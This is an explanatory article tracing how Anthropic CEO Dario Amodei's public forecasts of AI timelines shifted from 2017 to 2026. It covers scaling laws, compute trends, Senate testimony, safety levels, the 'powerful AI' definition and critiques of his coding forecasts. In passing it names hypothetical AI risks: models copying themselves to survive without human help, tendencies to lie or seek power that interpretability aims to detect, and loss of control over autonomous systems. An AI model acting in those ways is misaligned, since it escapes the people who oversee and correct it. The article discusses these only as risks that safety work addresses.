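# How Dario Amodei's AI timeline statements changed, 2017–2026

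## 2014–2020: confidence in scaling, but no date

Dario Amodei is an American artificial intelligence researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He trained as a physicist, worked at Baidu and Google, joined OpenAI in 2016 and later led its research, then left at the end of 2020 to co-found Anthropic. In 2017, in his first public remarks on when AI will match or surpass people, he gave no date. In 2026, he thought it was at most a few years away and asked the industry to slow down.

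Most of those remarks rest on a claim about compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. A language model trains by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that actually came next. A scaling law is a measured pattern in which loss falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions, such as winning a game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term Amodei generally used in 2017, means AI that matches humans across most mental tasks.

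### Speech, games, robots, text

As a student, Amodei read the futurist Ray Kurzweil and thought machine intelligence was far off, so he took a doctorate in biophysics and studied the brain. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had changed his mind because of AlexNet, a neural network that did strikingly well at recognising images in 2012 (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*). Late in 2014 he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu.

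The job there was to build the best speech recognition system the group could, with plenty of data and graphics chips. Amodei tried the simplest things. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer and fed it more data, and it kept improving consistently. He calls this beginner's luck. Scaling up a network isn't the kind of new, clever-looking idea a postdoc has to produce. He told Lex Fridman in November 2024, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he took no precise measurements in those days and at first thought the pattern might be a quirk of speech recognition.

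Shortly before OpenAI started in 2015, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei explains this as meaning that a network will learn if it has good data and enough room, and if its training avoids numerical blunders. To him, the remark meant that the pattern he had seen at Baidu was general. At OpenAI he saw it again with Dota, a team video game that the lab's agents learned by reinforcement learning, and with robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample because progress there was slow, but Amodei thought the problem was a shortage of data, since he saw performance improve in the same way within the data that did exist.

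Text has no such shortage, and predicting it is harder than it sounds. If Mary puts an object in a room in a story and Chuck takes it away while she is out, a model has to work out what Mary believes to continue the story well. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had held this view in the abstract, and that GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, made it concrete for him. Alec Radford, who built GPT-1, showed that a model trained only to predict text could do quite different tasks after a little extra training. Amodei describes such a model as "halfway to everywhere".

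All of these are Amodei's recollections from 2023 or later, when scaling had already succeeded. He also told Fridman that when he first heard experts' objections, such as the claim that a network could learn syntax but never meaning, he assumed he was probably wrong.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Around 2017 Amodei set out his view in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He appears never to have published it, and its contents are known from his later descriptions, the fullest of them to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Besides language models, the document covered other research under way at the time, including robotics, reasoning as a separate problem, and the kind of RL that had produced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Amodei claimed that in all these fields clever new methods matter little compared with a short list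 of ingredients.

He thinks he listed seven factors. The first four are raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that can go on scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a set goal under RL. The last two concern normalising and conditioning the calculations so that a very large training run stays numerically stable. He said in 2026 that he still held the same hypothesis.

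As Amodei describes it, the list covers what to increase but not how much would be enough. A reader who accepted every item in 2017 could have believed that AGI was eight or eighty years away, depending on how much compute they thought it would take and how quickly they expected anyone to pay for it.

Amodei dates the document to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), likewise put GPT-1 two years before GPT-3. Amodei may mean that the results were circulating inside the lab, since he told Fridman that he first saw them in 2017. He also recalls that Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which makes a similar argument, came a couple of years after the document. Sutton's essay appeared in March 2019, so this slightly favours the earlier date. Amodei may instead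 have misremembered the year and written the document in mid-2018, after the two interviews he gave in July 2017. That would help explain why he sounded so much more cautious in them.

### What he said in 2017

The longer of the two is Robert Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Amodei was then working mainly on safety, in a team of two. He said AGI "definitely will eventually happen" and that he wanted to stay in research until it did, "whenever that is". When Wiblin asked whether it would be better for AI to come sooner or later, Amodei said the field was "relatively early in the game". He gave no year or probability, and Wiblin did not press him for either.

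His remarks on method only partly match the Big Blob. He was sure that systems that learn statistically from data had beaten systems built from hand-written rules. But he thought future systems might have neural networks driving a separate layer of logical reasoning, and he called RL the only existing approach that came close to capturing how an agent pursues long-range goals. He did not mention scaling up text prediction in these remarks.

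He was equally unsure what would follow AGI. If someone built it tomorrow and ran a hundred thousand copies, they might remake medicine within days, or they might just amount to some more people to talk to. Amodei guessed that things would move pretty fast, but added that he didn't think anyone knew what they were talking about on the question. Biology might turn out to be hopelessly complicated, or experiments might be impossible to speed up.

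He was torn on whether a later arrival would be safer. He said that safety considerations alone always favour more time, but that some of the hardest safety problems may be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case a delay would only postpone the rush to solve them. He added that he had little control over the pace. He had also once argued for building AGI soon because the world was fairly peaceful, but the politics of the previous year had made him less sure of that.

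Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who was looking into AI risk, talked to Amodei in the same month and published a summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). It says that AGI may take a long time, because it needs far more computing power or many new breakthroughs in learning, or it may arrive soon, because it needs only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling. The risk is much higher if it arrives soon, because most research effort had gone into making systems that predict and act, and very little into giving them complicated goals, so people would have little practice at specifying what they want.

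Kaufman's notes are the best evidence from the time that Amodei took seriously a short path through scaling, but they paraphrase him and give no probabilities for either case. In the summer of 2017, he regarded the short path as a real possibility that should shape safety work, though nothing on record from that year shows him calling it the likely one.

### A trend in compute

Amodei's first published numbers on the pace of AI were for compute, an input to AI systems. In May 2018 he and his colleague Danny Hernandez wrote OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which estimated how much compute had been used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips, the training time and the speed of the chips, which they assumed was about a third of the theoretical maximum. They aimed for estimates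 accurate to within a factor of two or three.

That margin is small compared with the trend. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo, in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. (The research group AI Impacts, in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), quoted an earlier wording of the post that gave 3.5 months.) Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, has a doubling time of about two years and would have given a sevenfold increase. Faster chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

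Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so spending on them could still grow a lot. They wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but that past trends were not enough to predict how long it would last or what would happen while it did.

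The caution was wise, because growth in training compute slowed. GPT-3, the largest neural network when OpenAI announced it in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Branwen pointed out that this was only about twice the figure for AlphaGo Zero. At tenfold a year, compute would have grown several hundredfold in the two and a half years between them.

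### GPT-2 and the question of when he became sure

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-1 had learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and with this broader data the model began to generalise. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that when GPT-2 was shown a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. It could also translate a sentence into French after seeing five examples, though so badly that looking up each word in a dictionary might have worked better.

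In *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, Amodei named GPT-2 as the moment that gave him confidence. He and his colleagues saw it as a first attempt at something with no obvious limit, while some people saw a bot that translated badly.

This is hard to reconcile with his other accounts. He told Fridman that his conviction formed somewhere between 2014 and 2017. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 and 2020 he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise the scaling laws. And he told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he "wasn't sure", and that it was "a 50/50 thing". The accounts are consistent if he noticed early that bigger models do better and only later came to believe that scaling would be enough to reach human ability. In that case, he was more confident than other people in 2019 but still put the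 chance no higher than 50%. It is also unclear what the 50% was a chance of, because he mentioned it while discussing what would happen within ten years but did not say that he had a ten-year limit in mind in 2019.

### A law for loss

The informal pattern from Baidu became a formula in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, Amodei among them, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of data and compute and found that loss followed simple power laws. For compute the law is

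loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute, on condition that the lab divides it well between a bigger model and more training, and that data does not run short. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, a cut of about 11%.

Each tenfold increase in compute brings only a small improvement. A model with a loss of 2.3, measured in natural logarithms, typically gives the correct next word a probability of 10%. With ten times the compute, its loss falls to about 2.05 and the typical probability rises to about 13%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The trend also cannot continue forever, because no model can predict human writing perfectly.

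The regularity of the curve impressed people. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss was about what one would predict from the smaller models. Branwen had expected the gains to be flattening by then and admitted he was surprised.

Together, the law and the 2018 trend were enough to estimate when loss would reach a given level. If compute grew tenfold a year, loss would halve in about six years. Estimating a date for AGI also required knowing which abilities went with which level of loss, and nobody knew that. Amodei explained the difficulty to Patel in 2023, in the same interview in which he made one of his first dated forecasts. He said that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that specific abilities are "very hard to predict". He compared this to the difficulty of forecasting the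 weather on a particular day, even though averages are easy to forecast.

In arithmetic, for example, the probability that a model gives to the right answer may climb from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand and then to one in a thousand as models grow. The model still gets the sum wrong at each of these stages, so its score on a test that counts correct answers stays flat before rising sharply. A steady process may well underlie this jump, but Amodei said that he did not understand the process, and it doesn't help much in predicting when an ability will appear until someone knows what to measure and where the threshold lies.

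Amodei was surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python, which the formula for loss had not predicted. The conventional wisdom at the time was that such models could not reason at all. He estimated to Midha that Python made up between 0.1% and 1% of the text OpenAI had scraped from the web, and nobody had tried to select it. He took this as a sign that programming would improve enormously once a lab worked on it.

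In 2020 Amodei was also unsure whether scaling was still the best use of additional money, though he never doubted that it would keep working. He told Patel that GPT-3 had seemed to him to have grasped the essence of language, and that he had wondered whether adding RL would be more efficient than making the model bigger. One idea was to spend as much compute on RL as on the original training. In 2023 he cited this as a case where he had not been prescient.

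Amodei was also surprised to find that the human range of intelligence is wide and that models enter it at different times for different tasks, which affects what a date for AGI would mean. Some writers on AI had placed the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a line of intelligence, so that a machine would pass both at nearly the same moment. By 2023, Amodei thought models might be close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, while they still made silly mistakes in simple proofs. He said he would not have expected that at all ten years earlier.

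Amodei's budget is a clearer sign of his confidence at the end of 2020. Midha recalls a call from about that time in which Amodei and a co-founder said they wanted to start Anthropic and could probably get by with "like $500". Midha thought they meant $500,000, but Amodei meant $500 million.

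## 2021–2024: the first dated forecasts

Amodei appears to have made no dated public forecast in Anthropic's first two years, 2021 and 2022. In *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), he told the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein that the models had kept improving in that period while the public paid surprisingly little attention. He had begun to wonder whether he was right about the technology but wrong about its economic value. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, three years' worth of excitement seemed to him to arrive at once. By the summer of 2023, senators wanted to hear about AI, and he started to say how many years he expected developments to take.

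### A warning to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Amodei appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) he sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. Bias, misinformation and privacy breaches were already present or about to be. He most wanted the senators to think about the dangers he expected in two to three years, mainly the misuse of AI to cause large-scale destruction. Loss of control over highly autonomous systems, which at the extreme might threaten humanity as a whole, was further off, and he gave no date for it.

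He based the window on the growth of three quantities that, multiplied together, roughly measure the power of an AI system. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of the chips doubled every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms doubled about every year. Together, these figures give growth of about six- to twentyfold a year, or about 30- to 8,000-fold over two to three years. Even the low end is a large increase. Amodei thought that by then AI might help produce "extraordinary insights" across much of science and engineering, and that the same skills would let many more people do serious harm.

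His main example was biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the specialist knowledge that someone planning an attack would need but could not find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the models he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that they would supply everything that was missing if nobody put suitable safeguards in place, though he did not predict an attack.

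The condition about safeguards soon disappeared. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken version of the sentence with the same window and "substantial risk" but no mention of safeguards. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gives only the near end of the window, "as little as two years". Bloomberg News's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reports a warning, absent from the written testimony, that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence.

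About a week after the hearing, Patel asked Amodei whether people in AI were too worried. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and by 2023 that fear looked laughable. Amodei, who had co-written the announcement, replied that OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and had been open about how little it knew. He said he now had far more evidence, because he had watched many abilities appear in models since then. But he would not call the danger certain within two or three years, saying "It could be 50-50."

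That figure is useful because his other wording suggests higher odds. A few minutes earlier, he had told Patel that the trend from older models to newer ones showed "every sign" of a real problem in two or three years. His best-known forecasts over the next year and a half gave no probabilities, so readers have to guess how likely he thought something was when he said it "could" happen.

### An educated person, for an hour

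Patel also asked when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. The one he chose was that a model would seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He thought that could happen in two or three years, which means between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026.

This is a fairly modest test, since the model would not have to hold a job or finish a long project. Patel compared it to a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. At the time, Amodei rated Claude as about equal to an intern in most areas but said it might be better than anyone at Anthropic in a few.

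He distinguished this threshold from three others: AI that takes over most AI research, AI that seriously changes how the economy works, and AI that endangers human existence. A model that passed the conversation test might do none of these, and he suspected it would not yet be an existential danger. He had said a little earlier that he suspected all the thresholds would come within a few years, but when pressed for dates, he said only that things got "a little murky" beyond the conversation test.

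Patel asked how a model could pass for an educated person and still not replace people at work. Amodei answered that in AI research, beating the average person at every task isn't enough, because the model has to speed up the thousand or so experts who are best at the work. Ordinary companies face friction because even if a chatbot could in principle do everything a customer service department does, someone still has to fit it into the company. Many of Anthropic's customers were using the models far less efficiently than they could have. Diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a new capability through the economy, became a large part of Amodei's later forecasts.

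He said the main thing that could prevent his forecast from coming true was a deliberate slowdown for safety, whether companies chose it or governments imposed it. He had already told the senators that strict safety testing might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. He worried less about technical obstacles. The labs might run out of data or compute, but he didn't expect them to. If bigger models stopped improving regardless of architecture, he would suspect the training objective, because a model that learns to predict every word may give too little weight to the rare words that matter most in, say, a difficult program. He would be very surprised if this happened, though he allowed that "we could hit a wall tomorrow".

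Amodei did not calculate the two or three years from a formula. Patel pointed out that some trends worked in opposite directions, since each further cut in loss takes more compute, while AI that helps with research could speed up progress. Amodei said the net effect was very unclear. The loss curves were already starting to bend, but he expected spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold. He believed in recursive self-improvement, in which models help build better models until they do most of the work. But he was "skeptical of any kind of precise mathematical or exponential prediction" of how it would go, and called the trend "a metaphorical exponential".

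### Danger levels instead of AGI

In September 2023 Anthropic published a plan that ties safety measures to what its models can do. The plan defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and models at higher levels have to pass stricter tests. Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 when Amodei spoke to Klein in April 2024. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of biological or cyber attacks. It would reach ASL-4 if it could greatly strengthen a hostile state's military abilities or came close to being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

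Klein asked for a rough guess at the dates. Amodei said that ASL-3 could easily come that year or the next, and ASL-4 "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". He added, "I don't know. I could be wrong."

The ASL-4 forecast is hard to score because its window is four years wide and Anthropic had not finished defining the level. Whether a model counted would depend partly on criteria the company wrote after the forecast. Amodei was more definite about what ASL-4 would mean for policy. He thought ASL-4 was perhaps one step short of truly existential dangers, and that governments might need to help manage the technology once it reached that level. If safety required a pause, he thought stopping for a year in 2027 was probably feasible, but ten years would be really hard.

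He also gave Klein shorter forecasts for agents, models that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He expected models to start booking trips and using websites within three to 18 months. Doing everything a junior software engineer does was harder, because it takes long chains of actions, easily 20 or 30 of them. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 30 steps in a row only about 74% of the time. At 99.9% it succeeds about 97% of the time. Amodei guessed that agents would need one to four more generations of models to work really well, with a new generation every four to eight months, and turned this into "3 to 24 months or something like that". (The multiplication actually gives four to 32.)

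Amodei told Klein that his only evidence for the trend was that it had held for the last few years, and that he was assuming by induction that it would continue. He sounded less sure about the biological risk than he had before the Senate. He said the many people who dismissed it might be right, since there was no "direct hard evidence" yet.

In his introduction, Klein summarised Amodei as expecting the systems of science fiction in "two to five years", without specifying which abilities those systems would have. Amodei himself no longer thought of AGI as a single point in time. He had found the term useful ten years earlier, when researchers were building narrow systems such as cat detectors and he wanted them to aim for something general. Now he compared it to a trip to Chicago, where people who have reached the city stop talking about Chicago and ask which neighbourhood and street they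 are going to. He saw a smooth curve with "no one point that's meaningful", but six months later he gave a date for one point on it.

### Powerful AI

That date is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about the good that AI might do. Amodei wrote that he disliked the term AGI because it was imprecise and had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI", and he defined it at some length. It would probably resemble the language models of 2024 in form, though it might have a different design or consist of several models working together. It would have six properties:

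- **Intelligence.** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- **Interfaces.** It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, and it does all this better than the most capable humans.
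- **Autonomy.** It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and go off and do it like a smart employee, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- **Physical reach.** It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for itself.
- **Speed and numbers.** The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Slow software or the physical world may still hold it up.
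- **Cooperation.** The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces as human colleagues do, perhaps with groups of them specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei discussed the timing in only one sentence, writing that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that there were also "ways it could take much longer". Just before this, he had called its arrival a question of "when (or if)". For the rest of the essay, he assumed that it would come reasonably soon and described the five to ten years afterwards. He placed the defeat of most diseases and the other large benefits in that period, so even on his earliest date they would be complete only between 2031 and 2036.

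Amodei's own definition also made 2026 a hard date to meet. It included the capacity to run millions of copies of the model, which he wrote matched the size that computing clusters were projected to reach by about 2027. A model could therefore have been intelligent enough in 2026 without there being enough hardware to run a "country of geniuses".

In a footnote to the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but that this recursive self-improvement would matter less than people might imagine. He argued that extra intelligence adds little beyond some point, because experiments on cells and animals take time, some data does not exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly.

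### The bar had risen

Amodei's forecasts of August 2023 and October 2024 give similar dates for very different levels of capability. In August 2023 he forecast that within two or three years, or by August 2026, a model would seem well educated in an hour's conversation. Such a model might still be unable to work alone for an afternoon. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026", meaning AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners and works for days or weeks without supervision, in millions of copies.

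Powerful AI is much closer in capability to the thresholds that Amodei had called murky in 2023, above all AI that can take over most AI research. Fourteen months later, he named an earliest year for something of that kind. If anything, he had come to expect such AI sooner. It is impossible to say how much sooner, because he gave no probability for either forecast, and "could" covers a wide range of likelihoods.

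Amodei's definition of powerful AI did not change after October 2024. He repeated it in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), so it is fair to compare his later dates with this one.

Press reports of the essay were less accurate about what Amodei was forecasting than about when he thought it might arrive. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, kept his hedge by adding that it could take much longer, but used "AGI", a term he had rejected. The article concluded that he had no clear timeline and noted that Anthropic was looking for new investors. Business Insider, in *Here's how Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defines artificial general intelligence* (2024), set out his definition in some detail and reported that such AI might arrive as early as 2026, but left out that it could take much longer. Amodei had given 2026 only as the earliest year he thought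 plausible, so shortening his forecast to "AGI by 2026" turns it into a deadline.

### Extrapolating the curves

In November 2024 Amodei told Fridman that if recent trends continued, powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. One of those trends was progress on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. The best score had risen from about 3% at the start of the year to 50%, and he expected about 90% in another year. The leading companies were spending at a scale of roughly $1 billion, and he expected a few billion in 2025, more than $10 billion in 2026, and attempts at $100 billion clusters by 2027.

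A model that scores 90% on a programming test is still far from having the six properties described in the essay. To extrapolate from such scores to a model with all six, Amodei had to assume that other abilities would keep improving at a similar rate, including some that were harder to measure. He said he did not fully believe the straight-line extrapolation and thought a mild delay was most likely. He added that there were "still worlds where it doesn't happen in 100 years", but that their number was falling fast and he saw fewer and fewer convincing reasons why it would not happen in the next few years.

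Amodei was more confident about the hardware. Anthropic was then running thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of copies of a model. He said clusters would certainly be large enough to run millions within two to three years, whether or not the models were powerful AI by then.

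## 2025: "2026 or 2027" becomes the standard answer

In November 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI would probably arrive a little later than 2026 or 2027, the years recent trends pointed to. By the end of January 2025, he was calling those years the most likely. He and Anthropic repeated them throughout the spring, though they sounded much more certain at some times than at others.

### Same dates, different odds

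At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei told the Wall Street Journal that he did not know when AI would be better than people at almost everything. "I don't know if it'll be 2027," he said, according to The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025). He thought a later date was plausible, but not a much later one. He sounded surer in another interview that month, reported by The Decoder. His doubt that AI would surpass people was "greatly reduced", and he was "relatively confident" that models would gradually get better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years.

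Later that month, Amodei went further in writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost, and in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* he argued that the United States should still keep advanced chips out of China. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", with no mention of a delay.

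Amodei had a technical reason to be more hopeful than in November. Labs had begun training models to reason step by step with reinforcement learning, and they were spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. They could keep multiplying that budget for some time. He also guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about four each year. DeepSeek's models were roughly on that trend, so they did not change his dates.

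In February, after the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement under Amodei's name. It gave the date for a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The 2030 limit is more useful because, unlike "possibly", it can be shown to be wrong. If there is no powerful AI at the end of 2030, Amodei will have made a clear mistake.

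On 6 March Anthropic (2025) sent the White House science office its advice on a national AI plan, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the first page, however, it wrote without qualification that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI was also easier to meet than Amodei's, because the AI only had to match a Nobel Prize winner and the list of properties left out the millions of fast copies.

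Anthropic stated the forecast more confidently in its web post about the submission. It wrote "we expect" instead of "could", narrowed 2027 to "early 2027", and credited the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei did not make that forecast in the essay, where he gave 2026 only as the earliest date.

Speaking for himself that same month, Amodei gave a later range. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners, and able to do any remote work, in "another two years, three years, maybe four years" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). That range, March 2027 to March 2029, starts about where the web post's ends. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. He said the technology might also stop where it was, in which case people would laugh at him for ten years.

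A single forecast could explain nearly all of these statements: an even chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027, a 75% chance by early 2029 and a 95% chance by the end of 2030. If Amodei believed this, he could say that 2026–2027 was the most likely period, that he didn't know if it would be 2027, and that powerful AI would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. Only the web post is hard to reconcile with this forecast, and its wording was the company's.

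Amodei's confidence seems to have risen between November and January, but there is no sign that it kept rising. The boldest statements are the DeepSeek essay and the March web post, and more cautious ones came between them and afterwards. Both the essay and the post argued for government action, and near dates strengthen that argument. But the submission that officials received was more careful than the web post, so the audience explains only some of the difference. In mid-2025, Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology that as powerful systems came closer he had wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly". That explains why he spoke more forcefully, but doesn't show whether his estimate of the odds had changed.

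### The date as a premise

In April 2025, Amodei used the "2026 or 2027" date in *The Urgency of Interpretability* to argue for faster research on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. He hoped it would become something like an MRI scan that could reliably find many faults, including a tendency to lie or seek power, even in very advanced models.

Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought powerful AI could come "as soon as 2026 or 2027", and that it was "basically unacceptable" for people to have no idea how such systems work. On these figures, the scan would arrive three to nine years after powerful AI.

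Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, three years before the earliest date in Amodei's own bet. Its researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but they thought even a small model might contain a billion. Amodei also wanted export controls, which could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China and let them use part of that time to understand their models before going further. That lead would not cover even the three-year gap unless the research also sped up.

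The argument works even if powerful AI by 2027 is fairly unlikely, since a one-in-five chance would be reason enough to hurry. Amodei therefore needed only the weak phrase "as soon as", and his use of it doesn't show that he had become less confident since January. He thought the technology's progress itself was unstoppable ("We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it"), so his main remedy was to speed up the research.

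### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei also said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. In twelve months, he said, it "may" be writing "essentially all" of it. He did not specify whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to say what a program was for, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to their colleagues' work and judge whether it was secure.

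If Amodei meant all the code in the world, his forecast was wrong. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is rough evidence, but the shortfall is too large for errors in the estimate to explain. ITPro reported that Microsoft's chief executive had put the AI-generated share of his company's code at 30% in April 2025.

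The forecast was closer to accurate at Anthropic itself. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined this exchange in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Anthropic had published no precise figure, so he relied on public remarks and private conversations with employees. He concluded that AI wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If he also counted single-use scripts, AI's share across the company was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but he didn't think most people would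 understand the forecast that way.

Greenblatt objected more to Amodei's words "absolutely true" than to the missed date. He thought Amodei had an incentive to make his forecast look right, and he advised readers not to rely heavily on Amodei's off-the-cuff figures. But he also pointed out that journalists had dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast, so they reported a possibility as a prediction.

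A model can write all of a programmer's code without making the programmer much faster, because the programmer still has to tell it what to build, check the result and send it back for changes. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported Amodei as saying that teams were about ten times as productive. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, an engineer would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Amodei also said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, and perhaps more.

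The later evidence from Anthropic favours Amodei more. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months. By June, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put it at eight months. Cherny is not a typical engineer, but Greenblatt had guessed in October that AI would be writing 90% of Anthropic's code nine to 15 months after Amodei's forecast. If that was about right, Amodei was three to nine months too early about his own company.

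Amodei made a more ambitious forecast at Davos in January 2026. When the moderator reminded him of his 2026–27 date, he replied that he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off". According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said models "might be six to 12 months away" from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end. That includes the design and judgement he had left to programmers the year before. He expected AI programming to drive recursive self-improvement and bring powerful AI closer, although AI cannot speed up some parts of the process, such as chip manufacturing.

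Amodei's window runs from July 2026 to January 2027. By early December 2026, AI wrote most, but not all, of the code at the leading labs and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It did not write most of the code across the profession as a whole. 80,000 Hours' mid-2026 review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, listed complex real-world tasks among the models' remaining weaknesses. In one experiment it covers, AI managers tried to run a real café and shop and handle staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

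### Greenblatt's test of early 2027

In November 2025 Greenblatt challenged the larger forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years, but gave it about a 6% chance by early 2027. Because Anthropic's wording ranged from "could" to "we expect", he assumed the company meant a probability of about 50%.

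To make the forecast testable, he specified the work powerful AI would have to take over. It could do AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people had. In most scientific fields, it could do nearly all the remote research work of any given company or laboratory. It could also do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast will have failed.

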